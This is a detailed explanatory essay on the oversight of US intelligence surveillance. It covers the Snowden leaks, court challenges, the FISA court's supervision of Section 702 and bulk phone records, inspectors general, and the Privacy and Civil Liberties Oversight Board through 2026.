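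Edward Snowden's leak in June 2013 was harder to deny because he gave reporters documents. The first was a FISA court order that required a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. Later that month, *The Guardian* published a leaked history of STELLARWIND by the NSA's internal watchdog. The Snowden archive at York University's Glendon campus lists it as the Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009). Snowden has described reading a classified report on the programme as a turning point, though he has given different dates for when he read it.

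Two years later Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records but left Section 702 in force. The government also declassified many FISA court opinions and began to publish yearly figures on surveillance.

### How long the attention lasts

In a 2003 paper for the Wilson Center, Loch Johnson, a political scientist who had worked for the Church Committee, distinguished routine monitoring from the major inquiries that followed a public alarm. The alarms since 1975 were Hersh's articles, the Iran-Contra affair, a pair of intelligence failures in the early 1990s, and the attacks of 2001. The resulting inquiries involved about three years of intense investigation. For the other 28 years, by his reckoning, oversight depended on the few committee members who cared about it. He considered nine of the committees' seventeen chairmen active leaders.

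Some overseers became active only after the CIA had offended them. Johnson writes that Senator Richard Shelby took little interest in oversight until the CIA's director failed to invite him to a ceremony naming the agency's headquarters.

Johnson later compared ten shocks since 1947, including both scandals and intelligence failures. Oversight tended to be vigorous after heavy press coverage and weak after light coverage. The coverage may not have caused the oversight, since a serious abuse would attract both reporters and legislators. Party loyalty can also weaken the response. After the 2005 disclosure, the Republican-controlled Senate Intelligence Committee declined to investigate a Republican president's programme. After Snowden's leak, Johnson still thought that it took a shock to get Congress's full attention, according to the University of Georgia's *Congressional oversight*.

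### Why lawsuits rarely do the same job

A lawsuit could in principle force a ruling on a secret programme without waiting for Congress, but most suits fail on one of two rules before a judge considers whether the programme is legal.

The first rule is standing, which requires plaintiffs to show that the programme has injured them or is about to. In August 2006 a Detroit judge ruled that STELLARWIND's interception of calls was illegal. An appeals court threw out the case the next year because the lawyers, scholars and journalists who had sued could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their calls.

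The other obstacle is the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. If the plaintiffs or the defence need that evidence, a judge may have to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a military aircraft crash. The justices let the Air Force withhold its accident report without reading it themselves. The report became public decades later, and it described maintenance failures but gave little detail about the secret equipment on board.

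Most plaintiffs who challenge secret surveillance cannot show that it targeted them. In 2004, however, the Treasury accidentally sent lawyers for Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, a top secret document that they said proved the NSA had monitored them. The government took the document back, and an appeals court ruled that the lawyers could not use even their memories of it. They built a case from public statements instead, and in 2010 a judge found the surveillance unlawful. Two years later the appeals court reversed the decision because Congress had not allowed this kind of damages claim against the government.

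In February 2013, the Supreme Court's 5–4 decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* made standing harder to establish. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who regularly spoke with likely targets abroad had challenged Section 702. Some had started flying overseas to talk in person. The majority held that the threatened injury had to be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs would be injured only if the government targeted their contacts, used Section 702 to do it, got the FISA court's approval, and succeeded in intercepting messages that included the plaintiffs' own. They could not prove each step, and the majority said they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance that might never happen.

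This seemed to leave nobody who could challenge the surveillance, but Solicitor General Donald Verrilli had assured the justices that criminal defendants could. He said prosecutors had to notify defendants before using evidence derived from it. The majority repeated the point in its opinion. But no defendant had ever received such a notice. When agents used Section 702 material to obtain an ordinary FISA order, Justice Department lawyers disclosed only the later order.

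Verrilli learned of this practice that summer, after defence lawyers began pressing prosecutors about it. He argued inside the department that it had no legal basis. In October 2013 prosecutors sent the first notice, to a man in Colorado charged with supporting terrorism. Verrilli seems to have made an honest mistake, but the Court had relied on a safeguard that did not exist.

Snowden's leak helped plaintiffs overcome the first obstacle, the need to prove standing. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of the Verizon company named in the leaked order, so it could show that the NSA had its records. In the ACLU's case, an appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in 2015. But a plaintiff with standing can still lose because of the state secrets privilege. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had plausibly claimed the NSA was copying some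 of its internet traffic under Section 702. Wikimedia lost in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

### The trouble with depending on leakers

Leaks can do harm, though the harm is often hard to prove. In December 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, after a magazine published his name. The Church Committee had not named him, but defenders of the CIA used his death against the people investigating the agency, and the push for reform stalled within weeks, according to The Nation.

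Snowden took very different kinds of documents. The Week's *3008 Selectors* argued that virtually nothing in the leaked history of STELLARWIND damaged national security. But the House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of what he had taken concerned military and intelligence matters unrelated to anyone's privacy. Its members had reason to be hostile, since he had exposed a programme they had overseen. Even so, he had copied far more than he needed to reveal the collection of Americans' telephone records, and several published stories described spying on foreign governments, which is the NSA's purpose.

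Nobody elects leakers or checks their judgement beforehand. They disclose what they happen to know about and object to, so a harmful programme may stay secret if everyone working on it approves of it. Leaks can also come years after a programme begins. The NSA copied telegrams for thirty years before the public heard of it. STELLARWIND ran for four years before it was first exposed, and it took about another seven and a half years for Snowden to provide proof that the NSA was collecting telephone records in bulk.

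Thomas Tamm, a lawyer in the office that Baker ran, was one of the people who spoke to *The New York Times* about STELLARWIND. Some applications went only to the attorney general and the chief judge, which kept the programme secret from most of the court. Tamm later told *Newsweek* that this special handling had made him suspicious. In 2004 he called the *Times* from a payphone in a subway station. FBI agents searched his home in 2007, and he learned only in 2011 that he would not face charges.

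Thomas Drake, an NSA official, first complained through lawful channels about a wasteful surveillance project. The Defense Department's inspector general supported many of his allegations in a December 2004 report, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*. Drake later spoke to a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The case apparently grew out of the search for the STELLARWIND leakers. It collapsed the next year, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over his use of an NSA computer. By then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

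## How the FISA court supervises whole surveillance programmes

Between 2004 and 2007 the Bush administration brought STELLARWIND's surveillance under the FISA court's supervision. Before then the court's judges had mostly decided whether the government could monitor a particular person or organisation. Since then they have also approved rules for programmes that gathered the telephone records of millions of Americans or, under Section 702, the messages of many thousands of foreigners. A judge can't check every target of such a programme, so the court depends on the government to report whether it follows the rules.

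### What the court approves each year

The attorney general and the director of national intelligence begin the yearly process by signing certifications, each for a broad type of foreign intelligence. They submitted three in January 2025, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which the government published with the types blacked out. Each certification came with three sets of rules:

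- **Targeting rules** tell the NSA and the FBI how to establish that a target is a foreigner abroad.
- **Data-handling rules**, which lawyers call minimisation procedures, limit how long agencies keep messages and with whom they share information about Americans. The FBI must generally delete messages that nobody has reviewed within five years of the certification's expiry.
- **Query rules** say when staff may search what they have collected. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and keep the search narrow.

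The judge checks that the package is complete and that the rules satisfy both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The judge also asks whether the agencies are likely to follow the rules, given their recent record. If the judge finds a problem, the government must fix it within 30 days or stop the affected collection, though collection can continue during an appeal.

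The court's supervision works best when a judge can see the problem in the rules themselves. In February 2025 the court rejected the rules for a fourth certification, on drug trafficking. The certification would have let the NSA target foreigners who were likely to discuss the drug trade, even if they had no link to any foreign power. The judge expected this to bring in many more messages about Americans and ordinary crime, found the safeguards unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, and suggested how to fix them.

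Judges do not directly see how agencies apply the rules the court has approved. They learn of compliance incidents from the Justice Department's National Security Division, whose lawyers both represent the agencies in court and review their conduct. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), these lawyers receive logs of the FBI's searches every week and question staff about doubtful ones, but cannot access the FBI's systems themselves. They are independent of the FBI and have uncovered serious violations, but they are likely to miss searches that do not appear in the logs.

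Compliance reporting can break down even when an agency is honest. In August 2024 the NSA began moving its compliance reports to new software. Late reports about targets who might be Americans or inside the United States rose from 63 in the three months before September to 889 in the next three. The government told the court that only the reporting was delayed and that the NSA had not become slower to stop the surveillance.

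### Telephone records, 2009

In May 2006 the court let the NSA collect Americans' call records in bulk. The main safeguard was that analysts could search the records only for phone numbers they had specific reasons to connect with terrorism. The NSA also compared each day's new records with an alert list of numbers, and it told the court that every number on the list had met this standard.

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned at an NSA briefing that this was false, and told the court within days. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the standard. The NSA said some of its staff had thought the restriction applied only to records already in the archive, an explanation that Judge Reggie Walton said strained credulity. It also admitted that no single person had understood how the whole system worked, which, if true, meant that nobody at the NSA could have described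 it to the court accurately.

Walton asked whether he should hold anyone in contempt, but did not. In March 2009 he wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He ordered the NSA to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except in an emergency that threatened someone's life. The bulk collection continued. That September, after the NSA reviewed and repaired its systems, the court let it choose the numbers again.

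### Internet collection, 2011

Under Section 702, the NSA gets most of the messages it collects from companies that provide email and similar services. It takes a smaller share, about 9 percent in 2011, from the cables that carry internet traffic, a method it calls upstream collection. The court had understood that upstream collection captured individual messages to, from or about a target.

In May 2011 the government told the court that the NSA was also capturing bundles of messages, such as the contents of an inbox on a screen. If one message in a bundle was about a target, the NSA could also collect many others that had nothing to do with him. It had been doing this since before the court approved the first Section 702 certifications in 2008.

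Judge John Bates wanted to know how many Americans upstream collection affected, so the NSA examined by hand a random sample of about 50,000 items from six months of it. From the results, Bates estimated that the agency was gathering tens of thousands of messages a year between people who were all inside the United States. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major programme. The first concerned the telephone records. The public version of his opinion redacts the second, which probably concerned the bulk collection of internet metadata.

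In October 2011 Bates ruled that the data-handling rules for these bundles violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The NSA continued collecting the bundles but set apart those most likely to contain domestic messages, kept upstream data for two years instead of five, and barred analysts from searching it for Americans. Bates approved the new rules that November. The next year the NSA deleted the upstream data it had gathered before the change.

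### The "lack of candor", 2016–17

NSA analysts broke the new ban on searching upstream data for Americans. The agency's inspector general found many such searches in a sample from early 2015, and further internal reviews suggested that the problem was widespread. The government did not mention these reviews at a hearing on 4 October 2016. Three weeks later it told the court that analysts had been making the searches far more often than it had disclosed.

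Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed the earlier silence on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA. Many of the violations themselves seem to have been accidental. Some NSA systems searched upstream data by default, so an analyst who forgot to exclude it broke the rule. Collyer thought analysts should have had to choose to include it.

The court twice postponed its decision on the new certifications while the NSA looked for a solution. In March 2017 the agency offered to stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target's email address or similar identifier, and to delete most of its existing upstream internet data. Collyer approved the revised rules on 26 April, in an opinion summarised by Lawfare, a website on national security law. Since 2024 the law has banned this kind of collection outright. The episode is the clearest case of the court's pressure ending a form of surveillance,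 but the judge could apply that pressure only because the NSA's internal watchdogs had checked the agency's compliance.

### The FBI's searches, 2018 onward

The FBI receives a portion of the messages collected under Section 702, and its staff can search them for information about Americans. Early reviews found few problems, but from about 2016 Justice Department lawyers reported a growing number of improper searches, many by staff who fundamentally misunderstood the standard for searching. Staff could also run thousands of search terms in a single batch, so one mistake could affect thousands of searches. In March 2017 the FBI searched for more than 70,000 identifiers belonging to people with access to its buildings and systems, against its lawyers' advice.

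Judge James Boasberg ruled in October 2018 that the FBI's rules, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The government published the opinion a year later, and The Intercept's *2018 FISC Ruling Shows How FBI Abused NSA Mass Surveillance Powers* (2019) reproduces it. According to Lawfare, the FBI had offered to require a lawyer's approval before staff read the results of some batch searches, but had not offered to record which searches concerned Americans. The government appealed and lost on the record-keeping point in 2019.

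The FBI then changed its record-keeping, but the violations continued. The court still renewed the programme in November 2020 and April 2022. In one incident before the 2022 ruling, the FBI ran a batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An analyst justified it as an inquiry into foreign influence, but Justice Department lawyers found enough of a foreign connection for only eight of the search terms. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022) nonetheless accepted the FBI's rules as likely to satisfy the law, because the FBI had recently introduced further reforms. The judge warned that if these reforms failed, the court might have to limit how many FBI employees could see the messages.

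The official counts of the FBI's US person queries then fell steeply. Each year runs from December to November.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 figure was unusually high because batch searches in one investigation of foreign hackers accounted for most of that year's increase. Two changes the FBI made during 2021 plausibly explain the fall that followed. It began requiring a lawyer's approval for batch searches, and it changed its systems to leave out Section 702 messages unless staff chose to include them. Collyer had recommended the same kind of default for the NSA four years earlier.

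The share of FBI searches that failed the legal standard also fell, from about 4.2 percent in reviews that the court described in April 2024 to 0.9 percent, or 171 of 19,364 searches, by March 2025.

Some officials think the FBI now searches too little. Several told the inspector general that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline might be deterring staff from searches that could reveal a threat, and some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail". None of the staff he interviewed who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so, and neither he nor the FBI has studied why the number of searches fell.

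### The searches that nobody counted

The FBI's main system for searching these messages had a filter that left no record of its use. An agent reading the messages of a foreign official who had written to an American professor, for example, could pick the professor from a list of the official's contacts and bring up only her messages. This is in effect a search for an American, which requires a written justification and prior approval, but the filter let agents do it without either.

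Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter around August 2024 and promptly told the court, which ordered further reports. The lawyers concluded that using the filter counted as a search, and the FBI switched it off early in 2025. Later that year the bureau introduced a rebuilt version that records each use and prompts users for the required justification.

The lawyers thought most of the uncounted searches would probably have met the basic legal standard, since each one narrowed a search that already had to meet it. But they had no records to check this against, and even a search that met the standard could have been run without the extra safeguards for Americans.

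Supporters of the programme see the fall in searches as the main achievement of the 2024 law. Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former top lawyer, told CyberScoop that the drop was dramatic and that several official reviews had reported it without caveat. PCLOB credits advance approval with helping to reduce violations. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center and other critics reply that nobody can measure a decline when the FBI left searches that plainly met the legal definition out of its count.

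The critics are right about the 2024 figure, but the uncounted searches are unlikely to explain the whole fall since 2021. To offset the drop between 2023 and 2024, the FBI would have needed to run 51,576 more filter searches in 2024 than in 2023, or about 140 more a day. That is possible in a large agency, and no records exist to rule it out. But the drop between 2021 and 2022 was more than fifty times as large, and it followed changes that were likely to reduce searches.

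The increase in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The FBI disclosed it in a March 2026 letter to Congress, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Some of the increase may have come from the rebuilt filter, because searches made with it are now counted. But Wyden told fellow senators that searches in the category that includes politicians, activists and journalists more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI would not explain why.

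### The opinion of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year but objected to the agencies' filters. The opinion is still secret, so the public knows its contents only from press reports and hints by people who have read it. VPNLab.io (2026), a privacy news site that summarised those reports, says the court treated the use of filters to pick out an American's messages as a search and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling.

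The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, draws a harsher conclusion from the same press reports in *FISA Section 702* (2026). It says the FBI kept using a filter similar to the one it had switched off, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and the CIA had such tools too. If so, the 2025 counts are also incomplete. The department may sincerely have believed that these filters were legal. But if its lawyers approved a tool that the court later rejected, the court had been relying on reviewers who shared the agencies' view of the law.

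Eight days after the ruling, ODNI published a fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), which gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for the FBI's searches for Americans. The rate covers only searches that the FBI had identified as searches for Americans and the Justice Department had reviewed, so it excludes any that the FBI did not count.

The law requires the government to publish significant FISA court opinions within 180 days. The government released the March 2025 opinion on 12 September 2025 (ODNI, 2025), two days before the deadline. It missed the 13 September deadline for the 2026 opinion. The American Prospect (2026) reported that Ron Wyden had tried in the spring to make publication a condition of a short extension of the law, but that Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected. Cotton and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, instead sent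 the request for publication that Wyden read to the Senate in April.

On 26 October Wyden and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, accused the administration of breaking the law. In a letter to the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the attorney general, Todd Blanche, they demanded an explanation by 6 November. *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026) reports that Blanche had earlier promised to meet the deadline. Warner's office told Starks that Clayton's two predecessors had not responded to the committee's request, but that Warner expected Clayton to release the opinion.

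EPIC had requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 24 November it sued in federal court in Washington to obtain it. The government had still not released the opinion in early December, while Congress was considering whether to revive the lapsed law.

### Does the court restrain surveillance or make it legal?

The court has done both, but it has limited how agencies run their programmes more than it has questioned whether the programmes should exist. The table compares the five main problems in the published record.

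| Problem | Time before the court learned of it | Who found it | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone alert list | 2 years 8 months | Justice Department lawyers | Court approved each number for six months |
| Bundled internet messages | At least 2 years 8 months | The government, which wrote to the court | Stricter handling, older data deleted |
| NSA searches of upstream data | Up to 5 years for the full extent | NSA's internal reviewers | One kind of collection ended, most data deleted |
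| Improper FBI searches | Unclear | Justice Department lawyers | New records, approvals and defaults |
| Uncounted FBI filter | Unknown | Justice Department lawyers | Filter switched off and rebuilt |

People in the executive branch brought every one of these problems to the court. The judges have no investigators to send into an agency, but they can keep pressing it about a problem once they know of it. For example, a coding error in November 2020 stopped an FBI system from deleting old messages, and the FBI kept about 72 million items too long. The court required repeated reports, which showed that staff had opened 130,514 items after they should have been deleted. By the end of 2024 the FBI had deleted all but 380, which it needed for lawsuits or for recalling information it had already shared.

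The court's handling of bulk telephone records is the best evidence that it mainly makes surveillance legal. Its judges approved the collection more than thirty times from 2006, but none wrote an opinion fully explaining why the law allowed it until August 2013, after Snowden's leak. The court spent years enforcing safeguards on the programme, but in 2015 an ordinary appeals court, which heard both sides, found the programme itself unlawful. Bates's 2011 opinion also expanded surveillance in one respect, by letting the NSA for the first time search most of its Section 702 messages for named Americans.

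Ordinary courts have also been more willing to examine individual searches. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* discusses the case of Agron Hasbajrami, who pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism. In 2019 an appeals court held that the government could collect an American's messages with a foreign target without a warrant, but that searching them later might raise a separate constitutional question. In December 2024 a trial judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI should have obtained a warrant for its searches, though she allowed the evidence because agents had acted in good faith. Three months later the FISA court continued to judge searches as part of the whole programme.

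That approach partly depends on how much the programme intrudes on Americans. The court has often reasoned that Section 702 affects Americans less than traditional FISA surveillance does because it targets foreigners abroad. According to emptywheel's *The Rickety 702 System* (2021), a critical commentary on the court's opinions, the NSA and the FBI have always refused to provide the data needed to test this assumption. Bates got the NSA to count a sample by hand in 2011, and the court could ask it to do so again.

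## Inspectors general and the privacy board

The NSA's inspector general was the first to find the prohibited searches that led the agency to end one kind of upstream collection in 2017. He did not need a subpoena or a leaker because his staff worked at the agency and had the clearances to see its records.

Oversight officials inside the executive branch can see far more than a judge or a senator can, but they are easier to remove because the president can dismiss them. In one week of January 2025, President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general and every Democrat on the privacy board.

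### What an inspector general can do

Congress put inspectors general into a dozen departments and agencies in 1978, but for years it treated the intelligence agencies differently. The NSA's director, for example, chose the agency's inspector general until a 2014 law gave the appointment to the president and the Senate. Since 2010 another inspector general, in the office of the director of national intelligence, has covered the intelligence agencies as a group.

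Inspectors general have a legal right to their agency's records, and they can question its employees and subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors. They cannot prosecute anyone or order the agency to change anything, but they make recommendations and refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department.

Inspectors general normally report twice a year. An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem must report it to the head of the agency at once, and the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days. The CIA's director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days, so Congress learns that the investigation existed.

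These rights do not always produce quick or complete access. The White House kept the NSA's inspector general out of STELLARWIND for the program's first ten months. Even with full access, investigations are slow and usually start after the damage is done. Michael Horowitz began investigating the surveillance of Carter Page after it had ended, and he needed about twenty months to establish what had gone wrong.

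### The 2004 review of CIA interrogations

The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, began reviewing the agency's interrogations in January 2003, after a senior officer told him that interrogators had threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. Some employees had separately told his office they feared the agency was violating human rights. His staff interviewed more than a hundred people and watched interrogation videotapes that the Senate's investigators could never see, because CIA officers destroyed them in 2005.

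Helgerson finished his review in May 2004. He reported that interrogators had waterboarded one prisoner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, 183 times, and that they had used much more water than Justice Department lawyers expected when approving the technique in 2002. He concluded that the prisoners had provided useful intelligence, but he could not establish that the harsh techniques were the reason. He also found no evidence that the plots the prisoners described were imminent.

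The review had an immediate effect. Jack Goldsmith, who then ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, asked the CIA that month to suspend waterboarding, and the agency's director soon paused the other techniques too. But in 2005 the department approved the techniques again. Helgerson had found that the CIA's practice differed from the legal advice, and the department's lawyers resolved this largely by writing new opinions, which discussed his findings and limited how often interrogators could waterboard a prisoner.

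Congress did little with the review, partly because few members could read it. The CIA gave it to the leaders of the intelligence committees in the summer of 2004, but most members had to wait until 2006. The public first saw a substantial part of it in August 2009, after the ACLU sued.

In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, had one of his advisers investigate the office of the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson. Officers had complained that the office's inquiries were slow and unfair, and the complaints had some basis, since some officers had spent years under suspicion. But the director was now investigating the office responsible for oversight of his agency. Early in 2008 Helgerson accepted several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his staff.

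### How an employee can complain to Congress

A 1998 law lets intelligence employees take an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of the law, to Congress through an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If so, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. An employee whose complaint is rejected may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on protecting secrets.

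On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a group. The complaint alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. Atkinson found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on 26 August. Maguire had until 2 September to send it to Congress.

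Instead, Maguire's office consulted the White House and then the Justice Department. The department advised that the complaint was not an "urgent concern", because the law covers intelligence activities under the director's authority and the president's diplomacy is not one of them. This reading of the definition was defensible, but under the law the director "shall" forward a complaint that the inspector general has found credible, and nothing in it gives him power to overrule that finding. Nearly seventy inspectors general later asked the department to withdraw the opinion, warning that it would discourage people from coming forward.

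The complaint reached Congress because Atkinson wrote to the intelligence committees on 9 September to tell them it existed, without describing its contents. The House committee issued a subpoena, and newspapers soon reported the outline. On 25 September, the White House released its record of the president's call, which confirmed that he had asked for the investigation. Congress received the complaint the same day. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

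So the channel worked, but about three weeks late, and only because the inspector general, Atkinson, was willing to defy the people above him. In April 2020 Trump told Congress he was removing Atkinson because he no longer had full confidence in him. The law required 30 days' notice, but Trump put him on leave at once, which made the notice period meaningless.

### The dismissals of January 2025

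In 2022, Congress tried to strengthen inspectors general's protection against removal. A president must still give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, but must now also supply detailed reasons specific to the case. On the night of 24 January 2025, the White House dismissed about seventeen inspectors general without having given Congress the notice or the reasons. The short dismissal emails cited changing priorities.

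The group included Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, who had previously held the same post at the NSA. Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law in dismissing them, but she refused to reinstate them because the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

Her reasoning shows how weak the protection is. The notice requirement gives Congress a month to object but no power to block the removal, and in this case the president skipped the notice with almost no consequences. Trump's defenders point out that Ronald Reagan dismissed every inspector general when he took office in 1981, but the notice law did not yet exist, and Reagan rehired several after members of Congress protested.

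The administration also cut the offices that check surveillance day by day. In May 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, closed the bureau's Office of Internal Auditing, which Attorney General William Barr had ordered created in 2020 in response to the Page report. Its auditors had reviewed the FBI's searches of Section 702 messages during the years when violations fell. The FBI moved the work to its Inspection Division, which might do it equally well. But that division inspects everything the FBI does, and it could easily postpone an audit of search logs when other work seems more pressing.

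### Lawful, but is it wise?

Internal watchdogs mostly check whether an agency follows its rules. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who ran the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security in 2010 and 2011, thinks this leaves a large gap. In a 2015 article on the NSA, she used the term "intelligence legalism" for a system with many legally binding rules, some court enforcement, and a lot of influence for lawyers.

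By 2013 the NSA had about 300 people working on compliance. Schlanger argues that such people ask whether the agency *may* do something and seldom whether it *should*. A programme can satisfy every rule and still intrude on millions of people for very little benefit. She also thinks this legal work makes officials less likely to ask the second question, because they tend to treat the matter as settled once they hear that a programme is lawful. The rules often leave the government wide discretion, because courts and Congress wrote them to mark the outer limit of what it may do.

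The bulk collection of telephone records fits this argument well. From 2009, the NSA's compliance staff and the FISA court worked hard to control who could search the records. Much less attention went to whether the records were helping to catch terrorists.

One objection is that elected officials, not an agency's lawyers, should decide whether a lawful programme is worthwhile. Schlanger does not propose giving lawyers that decision. She wants to strengthen offices, inside and outside the agencies, whose task is to argue for civil liberties as a matter of policy. The NSA appointed its first civil liberties and privacy officer in January 2014. But such offices are easy to abolish. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed nearly everyone in the office Schlanger once ran.

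### Two designs for a privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is the only American oversight body that Congress specifically told to weigh the need for a counterterrorism programme against its harm to privacy. Congress has designed the board twice, and Judge Reggie Walton, formerly the FISA court's presiding judge, traced the changes in a ruling on its dismissed members. The ruling is attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), a filing in the government's appeal.

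| | 2004 law | 2007 law |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside the White House | Independent agency in the executive branch |
| Senate confirmation | Chairman and vice chairman only | All five members |
| Term | At the president's pleasure | Six years, with no mention of removal |
| Party balance | No rule | At most three members from one party |
| Supervision | By the president | No such provision |
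| Duty to inform Congress | A report each year | Reports twice a year, and testimony on request |

The privacy board's first design failed within three years. White House staff made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report and deleted a passage on counterterrorism programmes that intelligence officials had called "potentially problematic". Lanny Davis, the board's only Democrat, resigned over the editing in May 2007. He told Congress that the members could not oversee the White House while it treated them as part of its staff.

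Congress moved the board out of the White House that August but still refused to give it subpoena power. The board can ask the attorney general to subpoena someone outside the government, and the attorney general may refuse but must explain why. Inside the government, the board relies on agency heads to produce what it asks for.

The new board barely functioned for five years. The Senate confirmed no members until August 2012 and no chairman until May 2013, a month before Edward Snowden's leak created urgent work for the board.

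### The report on telephone records

A bipartisan group of senators asked the board to examine the programmes that Snowden had revealed. Its first report, in January 2014, covered the bulk collection of telephone records. Three of the five members disagreed with the FISA court, concluding that the statute the government relied on did not authorise the programme and that the programme violated another law protecting communications records.

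The board also reviewed a dozen cases that the agencies had offered as successes of the collection. The majority found none involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a "concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In one case the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group. He was not planning an attack, and the majority thought the FBI might well have found him without the records.

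The other two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins, had been Justice Department lawyers under President George W. Bush. They thought the government's reading of the statute was reasonable and that the courts should settle the question. They also objected to judging the programme only by the plots it had stopped, since officials could use it to check quickly whether a foreign plot had any contacts in the United States. This is a fair point, because reassurance has some value in a crisis, but it does not explain why the government needed everyone's records when it could ask telephone companies about particular numbers.

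All five members agreed on most of the report's twelve recommendations, including keeping the records for three years instead of five, but two dissented from the recommendation to end the programme.

President Obama announced his own changes six days before the report came out, after the board had briefed him on its conclusions. The collection continued until November 2015. The board was only one influence on Congress's decision to replace the programme, but unlike the FISA court, it gave legislators an official judgement, based on classified evidence, that the programme had achieved little.

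### Two reports on Section 702

In July 2014 the board judged Section 702 much more favourably. All five members found that the law authorised the core of the programme and that it had produced valuable intelligence. They worried about features such as searches for Americans, which they thought brought the programme close to the limit of what the Constitution allows. Privacy groups were disappointed, but the different verdicts on the two programmes made the board more credible, because officials could not dismiss it as opposed to all surveillance.

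The board's two reports of 2014 contained 22 recommendations. In February 2016 the board reported that the government had adopted all of them in full or in part, or had taken significant steps towards doing so. "Significant steps" is a broad category that could include recommendations that were never carried out. For example, the board had asked the NSA to publish figures that would indicate how many Americans' communications it was collecting, but in June 2017 the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, told the Senate that a meaningful count was not feasible.

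Walton cited the board's 2016 assessment as evidence that Congress took the board seriously. In it, the board credited a 2015 law with addressing most of its recommendations on telephone records. But this was the board's own account, and some of the reforms it counted also had more powerful supporters than the board.

By the time the board returned to Section 702 in September 2023, its members no longer agreed about searching the collected messages for information about Americans. The three Democrats recommended that the FISA court review each search individually. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, opposed this, as did the Biden administration, whose officials warned that it would slow investigations, according to PBS's *A key domestic surveillance tool should face new limits* (2023). All five members, however, wanted Congress to renew the programme.

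The board's main recommendation, a warrant requirement, failed in the House on a tie vote the following April. The board had split along party lines, which probably made its report easier to ignore than the unanimous one of 2014. But members of both parties voted for the requirement, so the board's Democrats were not simply expressing their party's position.

### Silencing a board with a quorum rule

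The board needs three members for a quorum, without which it cannot carry out many of its duties. On 21 January 2025 a White House official emailed the Democratic members asking them to resign by close of business on the 23rd. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten did not resign. They were then told in a second email that the president had already ended their appointments. When LeBlanc asked for the official document dismissing him, the White House official replied that the email served as that document.

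Trump had originally nominated both men during his first term. The Record reported that the third Democrat, board chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, had already planned to leave. She did not join the two men's lawsuit, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Williams, a Republican, was the only member left.

The dismissed members had been working on a new report on Section 702, which they wanted to finish before Congress decided in 2026 whether to renew the law. They told the court that the report was highly unlikely to be ready in time without them.

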